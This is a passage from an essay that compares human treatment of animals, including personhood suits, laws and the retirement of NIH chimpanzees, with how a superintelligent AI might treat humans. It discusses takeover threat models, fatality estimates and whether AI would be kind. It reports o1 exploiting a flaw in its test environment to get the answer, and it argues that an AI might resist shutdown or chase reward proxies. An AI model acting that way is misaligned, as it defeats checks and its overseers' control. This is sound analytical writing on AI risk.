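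The Albany judges anticipated this problem. They wrote that some humans can't bear duties, but human beings collectively can. DiFiore likewise said that animals can meet legal obligations "neither individually nor collectively". This preserves the conclusion by changing the argument, so that a baby has rights because it belongs to a species whose other members can bear duties. Wilson objected that social contract theory doesn't let some members of a species agree to the contract for the rest. It is also unclear why the relevant group should be the species rather than the great apes, which include humans.

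Companies bear duties, since they pay taxes and can be prosecuted. But DiFiore noted that courts don't let them use habeas corpus, because a company can't be imprisoned. Babies have this right although they can't bear duties, so the ability to bear duties is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Wilson thought the argument also confused two kinds of duty. If I have a right that you stay off my land, you have the matching duty. Likewise, a law against torturing dogs puts a duty on people, not the dog. Wilson would say that the dog has a right not to be tortured. DiFiore agreed that the law protects animals but did not accept that these protections amount to a right to liberty. Legal theorists have long argued over whether someone who can't enforce or waive a protection holds a right, and the animal suits haven't settled the question.

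The courts' position would be easier to defend if it left duties out. Judges could say that human rights belong to all humans, whatever their abilities, because any test of ability would endanger the weakest people. Welfare laws could then protect animals separately. Many people would find this reasonable, and it fits DiFiore's statement that the writ protects humans because they are humans, though the commentator in Verdict called her reasoning largely circular. But on this view, no degree of intelligence would give an animal a right to liberty.

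Wilson took the other side but reached a similar view, that an elephant's rights depend on what people decide to grant. He wrote that people give rights to children and disabled adults simply because society wants to, and that humans should have greater rights than elephants "if only because we make the rules".

### Judges who ruled for the animal

Argentina has gone further than the United States. In December 2014, a federal court there wrote that animals should count as holders of rights. The case concerned Sandra, an orangutan who had spent about 20 years at the Buenos Aires Zoo. The judges sent it to the city's courts without ordering her release, though news reports around the world said she had won habeas corpus and would go free. In October 2015, a city judge, Elena Liberatori, declared Sandra a "non-human person" and ordered better living conditions. Sandra reached a sanctuary in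 Florida in November 2019.

In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone in a concrete enclosure in Mendoza since her companions died. No American judge has done this for an animal. Mauricio ordered Cecilia's transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where Cecilia arrived five months later. The authorities had agreed to the move by the time of the ruling, so the case didn't show whether a judge would have forced it on an unwilling zoo.

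In 2020 Pakistan's Islamabad High Court recognised the legal rights of an elephant named Kaavan and ordered his release from the city's zoo, as the Nonhuman Rights Project has told American judges. The ruling followed years of protest about his conditions there, and he flew to Cambodia that November. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that wild animals can hold rights, under a constitution that protects the rights of nature. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had died in a zoo more than two years earlier.

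These rulings show that a legal system can recognise animal rights without collapsing. But they are a weak test of DiFiore's fears, because none led to a wave of successful suits for farm or laboratory animals.

### What the laws and declarations say

Campaigners have also asked governments to act. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri launched the Great Ape Project, which called for all great apes to have the rights to life, individual liberty and freedom from torture. No country has put all three rights into law, although news stories have sometimes suggested otherwise.

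| Text | A common description | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act, 1999 | It gave great apes rights | Restricts research, testing and teaching that use great apes |
| Spanish parliamentary resolution, 2008 | It gave great apes human rights | Asked the government to act, with no legal force |
| Indian government circular, 2013 | It declared dolphins to be persons | Told states to refuse permission for dolphin shows |
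| Canadian law, 2019 | It freed captive whales and dolphins | Bans new captivity and breeding, with exceptions |
| Declaration by Māori and Cook Islands leaders, 2024 | It made whales legal persons | Asks governments to recognise whales as persons |

**New Zealand.** Supporters of the Great Ape Project asked Parliament for the three rights and didn't get them. The law instead requires an official to approve any research on great apes. The research must be in the interests of the individual ape, or of its species if the benefits outweigh the harm. New Zealand had few great apes, all in zoos, and its laboratories weren't experimenting on them.

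In 2008, a Spanish parliamentary committee passed a resolution urging the government to support the Great Ape Project and ban harmful experiments on apes. The resolution would have let zoos keep their apes, and the promised law did not follow. A few years later, the European Union restricted experiments on great apes in all member states, with a narrow exception for emergencies. A 2023 Spanish animal welfare law gave the government three months to produce a great ape bill, but the government missed the deadline and was still consulting the public on the idea in 2024.

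India's circular reported some scientists' suggestion that dolphins be seen as "non-human persons" and gave this as a reason for not allowing dolphinariums. It is one of the clearest cases of an official policy that cites intelligence in its reasoning, but it gave dolphins no rights they could use in court. Several developers were planning dolphin shows at the time, but none was operating, so the government could stop the industry before it had owners and staff to defend it.

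**Canada.** The ban took three and a half years to get through Parliament, and it exempts animals that were already in captivity. Most of those belonged to Marineland, a park in Ontario with more than 50 belugas. Twenty whales died there between 2019 and 2025, including Canada's last captive orca. Marineland closed to visitors and asked to send its remaining 30 belugas to a theme park in China. The government refused in October 2025 because the whales would have had to perform. Marineland then said it might have to kill them. In early 2026 the government conditionally approved moving them to aquariums in the United States.

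The Pacific declaration, *He Whakaputanga Moana*, lists rights for whales such as freedom of movement and a healthy environment. Its signatories included the Māori king. It carries moral weight in communities that regard whales as ancestors, but it does not bind ships or fishing fleets. In 2025 a Tongan princess called for legal personhood for whales at a United Nations conference.

In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, as part of a settlement with Māori who had pressed their claim to it for well over a century. The river has no intelligence, but it gained personhood because it was important to people with a strong political claim. Chimpanzees have not gained personhood, despite sworn evidence about their minds.

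In 2024, Utah barred its courts and public bodies from granting legal personhood to animals, plants, bodies of water or artificial intelligence.

### How American laboratories gave up chimpanzees

The largest gain for captive apes came without any ruling on their rights. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary because researchers could use other animals, cell cultures or human volunteers instead. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, decided to retire about 310 of its 360 chimpanzees and keep the rest for possible future research.

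Over the next two and a half years, scientists applied once to use those 50 animals, then withdrew the application. NIH decided in November 2015 to retire them as well. By then the government had also listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so harming one in an experiment required a permit. Congress never passed a ban, though people often call these policies one, and a future government could change both.

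Likeness to humans did matter. NIH's director said that it made chimpanzees valuable for some research but also meant that using them required a stronger justification. That reasoning led to a stricter standard for chimpanzees than for macaques, which laboratories still use. But scientists could have met the standard if they had badly needed chimpanzees. Almost nobody tried, which suggests that the change did little harm to medicine.

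Retirement was also slow. In 2019 NIH said that about 40 chimpanzees at a facility in New Mexico were too frail to move to the national sanctuary. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the agency couldn't leave them there, because a law from 2000 promised retired research chimpanzees a place in a sanctuary. The ruling rested on that law, so the chimpanzees won nothing in their own names.

### Who gained and who paid

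| Campaign | Animals that gained | Time taken | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American habeas corpus suits | None by court order | 13 years so far | Legal costs and staff time |
| Rulings for Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan | 3 | Five months to five years from first ruling to sanctuary | One exhibit at each zoo |
| Retirement of NIH chimpanzees | About 360, though some died waiting | Four years from the review to the final decision | A research method that scientists rarely needed |
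| Canada's cetacean law | Animals that parks would have caught or bred | Three and a half years | Future shows and breeding |

The American suits discussed here, and an earlier one in Connecticut for three elephants, sought freedom for more than 25 chimpanzees and elephants. The NIH decision alone benefited more chimpanzees than all these suits would have if they had won.

In nearly every successful campaign, the people who conceded gave up something they hardly used or had never had. New Zealand had no ape laboratories to close. The Californian city of Ojai passed the strongest formal protection in 2023, when it gave elephants a legal right to liberty, but it had no elephants. Most of the countries that voted for the whaling moratorium had little or no whaling to give up. Owners who did have something to lose fought back. The Cheyenne Mountain Zoo called the suit against it frivolous (Cheyenne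 Mountain Zoo, 2025) and complained of the "valuable time and money" spent on 19 months of attacks (Colorado Politics, 2025).

Losing these cases would also have harmed zoos much less than similar losses would harm farming or drug research. Honolulu's zoo would have lost two elephants, and visitors could still have seen its other animals. American judges still refused, which is some evidence against the idea that proof of intelligence persuades those in power. But many of them refused because they didn't want to set a precedent, and some plainly sympathised with the elephants. Legislators can make an exception for particular species without worrying about precedent, as Canada's did for whales and dolphins.

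Humans argued both sides of these cases. Happy's lawyers brought in experts who discussed elephants in general but did not comment on how Happy was living. The zoo's chief vet said a move would cause her serious stress. In Colorado, the trial judge found that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown it could speak for the elephants any better than the zoo that kept them.

One chimpanzee, Bruno, asked to be let out of his cage at a biomedical laboratory. Researchers had taught him some American Sign Language, and when the psychologist Mark Bodamer asked for his name, Bruno signed "key" and "out", then repeated "out" several times. Bodamer signed back that he was sorry but couldn't. Welch retold the story in 2026, after lawyers had put it in their application for the seven chimpanzees in Michigan.

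## Would the reasons people harm animals apply to an AI?

People rarely hated the animals they harmed. Planters in Borneo wanted land, whalers wanted oil, and the fishers who killed dolphins in the Yangtze wanted fish. An AI could harm humans for similar reasons without being hostile to them. Some reasons wouldn't apply to an AI, because it doesn't eat meat or wear fur. The reasons that apply best are those where animals were in the way of something else people wanted.

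### The case that an indifferent AI would kill humans

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considers an AI that has no preference at all about whether humans live or die. Such indifference has kept many deep-sea fish safe from people. Soares gives three reasons why it wouldn't keep humans safe from an AI:

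1. Living things contain energy that the AI could use for its own goals.
2. The AI might also take the Sun's energy, for example by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would then freeze.
3. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first.

Space holds far more energy than Earth's plants and animals do, but Soares argues that an AI could take both, as long as harvesting the living things yields more energy than it uses. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends.

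Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, objected in the comments on the essay that Soares had left out the quantities. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A gain that small would matter less than even a tiny preference about humans, for or against. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

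Christiano accepts that an indifferent AI might kill people for resources but thinks three other causes of death are more likely. AIs at war with each other might seize resources or build industry in a hurry. A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over. Or an AI might have a particular goal that would kill humans if carried out, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

Soares replied that the essay was only about completely indifferent AIs, and agreed that showing AIs would be completely indifferent takes a further argument. The two therefore disagree more about how likely indifference is than about what it would lead to.

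### Using human bodies

People killed bison for their hides. An AI would have a similar reason to kill humans only if it wanted something from human bodies that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Soares quotes a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." That is true, but the same atoms are common in rock, air and seawater.

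Human bodies are also a poor source of energy. An adult's body contains roughly 125,000 kilocalories, or about 500 million joules. Burning all 8 billion people would release about 4 × 10^18 joules, less than Earth receives from the Sun in half a minute. Soares gives a stronger reason for an AI to harvest every living thing. He estimates from memory that burning the living world would yield ten times as much energy per square metre as a day of sunlight, but the AI could collect those ten days' worth of energy only once.

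Laboratory monkeys are a closer parallel. An AI studying human disease could have much the same reason to experiment on people as drug companies have to experiment on macaques. Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that a very capable system would follow an instruction so crudely. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Even an old model can recognise the problem, but its answer is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do. British pork-eaters also gave sensible answers about how clever pigs are, but they ate pork anyway. It matters more that an AI might have cheaper ways to test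 drugs than infecting people, as American laboratories had alternatives when they gave up chimpanzees.

### Taking the land and the sunlight

An AI could also want the resources humans depend on, as planters in Borneo wanted the orangutans' land. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an AI that seeks resources will get them in the most efficient way it can, which may mean taking what humans own.

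Some people find this unlikely because the solar system is so large. Earth receives only a very small part of the Sun's light, and a short calculation shows how small. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with Earth's radius, *R*. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². So Earth's share is:

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*²

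Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres:

(6.4 × 10^6)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with collectors all around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of its power.

Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that humans aren't safe just because a superintelligence would give up little by sparing them. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take about the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault could easily send you $77 but won't, because being able to afford something isn't a reason to do it. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would be very unlikely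 to choose any particular use for the money, because there are so many.

Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Feeding them from crops would take much more, because plants turn only a small part of the light into food.)

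Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. People killed many orangutans that could have lived on inside plantations. But the Arnault comparison applies only to an AI that has no wish to spare humans. Christiano argues that when sparing them takes so little, even a very weak wish might be enough.

It is also unclear whether an AI would want so much energy. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would count as a failure. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a target that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.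 But persisting at one task is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy.

Thorstad finds a gap in the usual argument that AIs will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. An argument that an AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that the AI would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently and would care too little about people to hold back.

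Thorstad's criticism is fair when applied to arguments that stop at the usefulness of power. But many people who would never rob a bank have cleared orangutan forest or bought the palm oil grown there. Their scruples about taking other people's money did much less to stop them from harming apes, so Thorstad's example is reassuring only if an AI has scruples about harming humans.

### Dying as a by-product

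Nobody gained anything from the death of the last baiji, or from the cyclone that hit the Tapanuli orangutans. An AI could cause this kind of harm without wanting anything that humans have, if industry were large enough to change the planet and the AI had too little reason to be careful. Christiano considers a ruined climate more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that human extinction could be as incidental as the daily deaths of insects on motorways.

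The heat from an AI's industry could be enough to harm people. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use on the ground doubled 13 times, it would release more heat than Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the average temperature would rise by at least about 50°C. If energy use doubled every year, this would take 13 years. An AI could avoid this by moving its factories into space, but that might slow it down.

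Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay would lose the AI some resources because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. But Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually use.

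The ways of keeping humans alive that use the fewest resources are not very attractive. An AI might let the oceans boil and put people in shelters, or scan their brains and run the scans as software. Humans in the shelters would survive as a species, which is the first level of sparing, but they would hardly be running their own lives. Preserving Earth itself would take more, though Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

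A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that some kinds of caring don't shrink as the alternatives grow, and that few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. So the same sacrifice could seem trivial to one AI and enormous to another, depending on how their goals work.

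### Removing a threat

Farmers kill orangutans to protect their crops. Apes have never threatened human control of the planet, but humans could threaten an AI's control, especially by building a rival AI. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch all of them forever. Christiano agrees that this could motivate a weak AI, but expects a very powerful one to be able to guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

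If Christiano is right, the danger from this cause would be greatest early on. But the danger to animals mostly grew over time, as better weapons and ships made people a greater threat to whales and apes.

### Rivals who can't afford restraint

A whaling captain who spared a blue whale usually left it for another fleet. Christiano thinks similar competition between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay to spare humans might hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but it could be ruinous for one AI racing against others.

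Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one stops for a month to move people to safety. When it starts again, its rival is twice as large. If both then grow at the same rate, the AI that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half. That loss, a sixth of the total, is far larger than the billionth or less that Greenblatt estimates AIs as a whole would lose through restraint.

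Governments can get into the same position before any AI takes over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the most powerful AIs will probably serve states that want more influence, and that states which don't put power first are likely to lose ground to those that do. This could lead to catastrophe even if each AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

Rivals sometimes agree to hold back, as the parties to the 1911 fur seal treaty did. AIs might be better than governments at making and checking such deals. But another reader of Soares's essay pointed out that AIs could divide up the universe peacefully and leave humans out of the negotiations.

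The problem disappears if one AI quickly becomes much stronger than all the others, which Soares considers more likely than a long struggle. That AI could spare humans without losing to a rival, though nobody could force it to.

### Does an AI need a drive to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two go together in humans because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have more offspring. In their view, AI did not evolve that way, so it doesn't need a survival instinct or a wish to rule. Intelligence and dominance don't always go together in animals either. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet they live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy.

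Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders made dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce, and AI companies likewise drop or correct systems that behave badly. The article also describes Hendrycks's opposing view that competition among companies and armies is a form of natural selection that will favour selfish AIs. The comparison with dogs works only while people decide which systems come next. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the fear that an AI will help build far stronger versions of itself before humans can understand it.

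Most of the harm in the record didn't depend on a wish to dominate. The Soviet fisheries minister was trying to keep his job, and the tuna crews wanted tuna. None of them needed to feel superior to whales or dolphins. Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate, but they also write that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. An AI with a badly chosen goal could therefore do great harm without any ambition of its own. It also wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't finish most tasks once it is off.

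Their objection rules out some causes, such as hunting for sport or status, unless an AI picks up those tastes from human writing. The table gives a rough judgement of each cause.

| Cause of harm | Example from the record | What an AI would need | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, sport and status | Gorillas killed for meat | Human appetites | Not at all, or hardly |
| Other uses of bodies | Macaques in laboratories | A use for humans with no cheaper substitute | Weakly |
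| Land and energy | Forest clearing in Borneo | Goals that always call for more resources | Strongly, if the AI has such goals |
| By-products of industry | The baiji | Fast growth on Earth and too little care for humans | Strongly |
| Removing a threat | Orangutans killed in farmers' fields | Humans who can still interfere | Strongly at first, weakly later |
| Rivalry | Whaling fleets | Several AIs that can't enforce a deal | Strongly, if there are several |

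### How many people would die in a takeover?

Axios notes that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The estimates below are personal guesses, and most assume an AI takeover has already happened.

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is the most detailed because it treats each cause separately:

- **Industrial expansion** has about a 25% chance of killing a large part of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.
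- **The takeover itself** kills about 25% of people on average if industry hasn't already caused extinction, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.
- **A positive wish to kill people**, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them, has about an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Greenblatt combines these into a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity that dies is:

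0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51, or about half

Greenblatt has changed these numbers several times. In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later edited this down to 20%. After publishing the 2025 estimate, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

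*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) argues that an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, because people wouldn't just wait while the oceans heated up. They would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would try to exterminate them. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The comparison explains the idea well, but it can't supply the odds because there are no past cases involving superintelligences to count.

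| Estimate | Outcome, given an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that over 99% die; about 33% chance that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, later edit | 40% chance that over half die; 20% chance that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About half of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, later comment | 35% chance that industry kills over half; 25% chance of something like extinction |
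| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, though it adds that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, started from historical comparisons instead, and these suggested that AI control of the world is much more likely than human extinction.

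The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. Greenblatt counts scanning someone's brain and running the scan as death if the person wouldn't accept it even after thinking it over. Levin's 29% estimate, which is not conditional on a takeover, covers both extinction and a tiny number of people surviving in something like a zoo.

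## Would the reasons people spare animals apply to an AI?

Much of the disagreement over how many people would die in an AI takeover is about whether the AI would want humans to live. People have spared animals because they felt sorry for them, found them interesting or saw a likeness to themselves. Those feelings mostly helped when sparing the animal required little sacrifice. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, so an AI could easily meet that condition. It is much less clear whether an AI would have the feelings. Developers train AI systems to behave as if they care about people, but nobody knows whether a far stronger system would still behave that way, or what its version of caring would be like.

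### How much kindness would be enough?

In 2023, Christiano and Soares debated whether a powerful AI would have slight kindness, a very small but real wish that existing weaker beings get what they want. A slightly kind AI wouldn't make large sacrifices for humans, but it would help them when doing so took almost no resources.

Christiano argues that people care a little about what a cow wants, as well as liking how cows look in a field, and that they don't kill cows for trivial gains. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Humans are the only powerful species anyone has observed, and by Christiano's estimate they would devote at least a million times that share, so he thinks such confidence needs a strong argument.

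Conservation spending provides a rough check on Christiano's figure. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a millionth of that is about $100 million. The projects that Guenard and colleagues analysed received nearly $80 million a year, which probably excludes most government spending on national parks. Christiano's figure looks reasonable as a measure of spending, but this money keeps species alive, which isn't the same as giving animals what they want.

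A commenter on the debate pointed out a bigger problem, which is that people spend far more on things animals would hate than on helping them. The world spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on meat, about ten thousand times the one-millionth share in Christiano's argument. A small wish to help pigs does little for them when people have a much stronger wish to eat them. Christiano's argument therefore works only for an AI that has no strong reason to harm humans, and he limits it to that case.

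Soares doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. People who met a young alien civilisation would probably try to improve it by human standards too. So stronger beings that set aside a very small share of their resources for weaker ones might still use it for something other than what the weaker ones want.

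Soares also thinks there are many ways to "satisfy" someone's preferences, and that most of them end badly. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people avoid ruining themselves. It might also have to decide whether a baby wants to grow up. On his view, humans would welcome only a few of the ways an AI could care about them.

Christiano replied that ordinary helpers don't behave like this. They try something else when the people they are helping say they hate the help. He argued that a helper can notice that people don't want to die without solving moral philosophy. Another participant added that someone who is unsure how to help an alien civilisation can leave it alone.

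Christiano has the better case on survival, because "don't kill them" is an easy wish to understand, but Soares has the better case on whether humans would run their own lives, because an AI that helps people can keep them alive and still steer them. During the exchange, Soares conceded at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep and reshape humans instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry, that a superintelligence might come to see "what existing humans want" as a confused idea. Many people similarly stopped caring about pleasing the gods of the sky when they no longer believed in them. Christiano doesn't believe that people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they thought for longer. A kind AI might also prevent such a change in itself, but only if it foresaw the change in time.

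### Does training favour kindness more than evolution did?

Humans are a sample of one species, and their kindness could be an oddity. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that helped make people kind. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, and people understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. An AI would not share most of that history.

Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, kindness can develop in many ways, and some of them might apply to another sort of mind. Giving up a trillionth of its resources would also hardly put an AI at a disadvantage, so there would be little pressure in training to remove such a weak wish to be kind.

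Developers also try to make AI systems kind. They train language models on human writing, both kind and cruel, then reward answers that people or other models rate as helpful and harmless. Human evolution involved no such effort. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet some people still care about other species, such as whales.

Yudkowsky answers that our ancestors did well if they liked sugar, fat and sex, but people later invented ice cream and condoms, which let them satisfy those urges without improving their health or having more children. An AI that developers reward for pleasing people might similarly come to want something that merely accompanied human approval during training. If it wanted expressions of gratitude, for instance, it could write its own thank-you messages and no longer need people. Christiano replies that the process that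 led to ice cream also led to kindness towards animals, so it can't be evidence only against AI being kind.

Christiano did find one difference between evolution and training compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could gradually remove any kindness that lowers the AI's score. Whether this happens depends on the tasks. Concern for humans probably doesn't affect a model's score on a geometry problem, but it could lower the score of a model whose developer rewards only profit.

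Training therefore gives more reason to expect an AI to care about humans than evolution gave to expect humans to care about whales. It gives much less assurance about exactly what the AI would care about.

### Saving pandas and improving parasites

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the narrow-target argument on the website for their 2025 book. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they point out that people conserve animals selectively. People campaign for pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which raised its young in its stomach, died out. Many people would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The funding records support this part of the argument, since most conservation money goes to a few large, familiar animals.

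They also claim that people would edit much of what they preserved if they had the technology. Screwworm fly larvae eat living animals. People who wanted to save the fly might still alter it to lay its eggs in plants, or at least to anaesthetise its victims. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change some of our mental states, and breed humans without loneliness or without music.

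Yudkowsky and Soares give darker examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all living things count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, because they expect an AI to kill everyone.

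The record is better evidence that people choose which species to keep than that they redesign them. Governments eliminated the screwworm from North America by releasing sterile males, and hardly anyone defended the fly. But many conservationists object to altering wild species, and park managers often let wild animals suffer because they think nature should take its course. People also haven't had the tools to redesign most wild animals, though they have been redesigning domestic ones for thousands of years.

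### Do dogs count as wolves that people spared?

Dogs descend from wolves that began living with people at least 15,000 years ago. There are now several hundred million dogs and about 250,000 wolves.

| | Species survives | Numbers hold | Individuals treated well | Run their own lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | Yes | No, though some populations are recovering | Often not | Mostly |
| Dogs | Yes, in altered form | Yes, far more than their wild ancestors | Pets often, strays often not | Strays partly, pets hardly |

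The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication is a likelier future for humans than extermination. People turned fierce wolves into loyal companions instead of wiping them out, and AI might make people dependent in a similar way. A commenter in a 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book found this hardly reassuring, writing that the wolves of 20,000 years ago, if asked, would not choose to become today's dogs.

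We can't know what a wolf would choose, but we can ask what we would choose for ourselves. Suppose an AI kills nobody and gives everyone a comfortable life, but decides who has children and favours calm, obedient people. After a few hundred generations, humans have many healthy, content descendants who would never think of disagreeing with it.

The AI has spared every person who was alive at the start. Whether it has spared the species depends on what people wanted to survive. It has if they just wanted descendants, but if they wanted a humanity that argues, explores and makes its own decisions, the AI has ended that without killing anyone. Humans change over the generations anyway, but normally nobody else decides how. Survival in an altered form therefore meets the first level of sparing at most, and fails the fourth.

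Affection doesn't prevent this kind of harm. People love bulldogs, but most bulldogs need a Caesarean to give birth because breeders have favoured large heads.

### Empathy

Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, has suggested that an AI could develop empathy without anyone designing it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he told Patel that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient itself. He thinks people feel for animals because the brain uses the same circuits to understand others as to understand itself, which is efficient.

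Nobody knows whether AI systems are or will be sentient. Even a sentient AI might understand people's feelings without caring about them, as a con artist can. An AI could predict exactly how a person would suffer and use the prediction only to get its way. An AI that did care about all sentient life might still not put humans first. If it counted other AIs as sentient, humans could soon be a tiny minority of those it cared about.

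Some developers want to train for care directly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* describes the company Softmax, which puts AI agents together in simulations designed to encourage cooperation. These simulations resemble the conditions in which people learned to care about their companions, but people who cooperated well with each other still hunted mammoths.

### Curiosity

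Musk expects that an AI that wants to understand the universe will keep humans around because they are interesting. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could investigate the world without being fascinated by any of it, just as chess programs win without a human player's determination.

Researchers sometimes give a program a kind of curiosity by rewarding it for finding things it can't predict. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested such a program in a virtual maze. When they added a television that showed random pictures, the program explored the maze much more slowly, because the television never became predictable. Artificial curiosity can therefore lead to interests that few humans share.

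An AI interested in minds might still build more interesting ones than ours, or be satisfied with a record of humanity. Musk argues that destroying humans would destroy the information they carry, but an AI could scan people's brains, store the scans and then do as it liked with the people. Smithsonian collectors similarly killed the last elephant seals they could find to keep them as museum specimens.

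Even among humans, curiosity about predecessors isn't universal. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* that systematic archaeology is almost unique to the modern West. Other civilisations read their ancestors' texts but seldom dug up their buildings to learn how they had lived. If most civilisations did not practise systematic archaeology, we can't assume that a superintelligence would want to study us.

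### Kinship and shared memories

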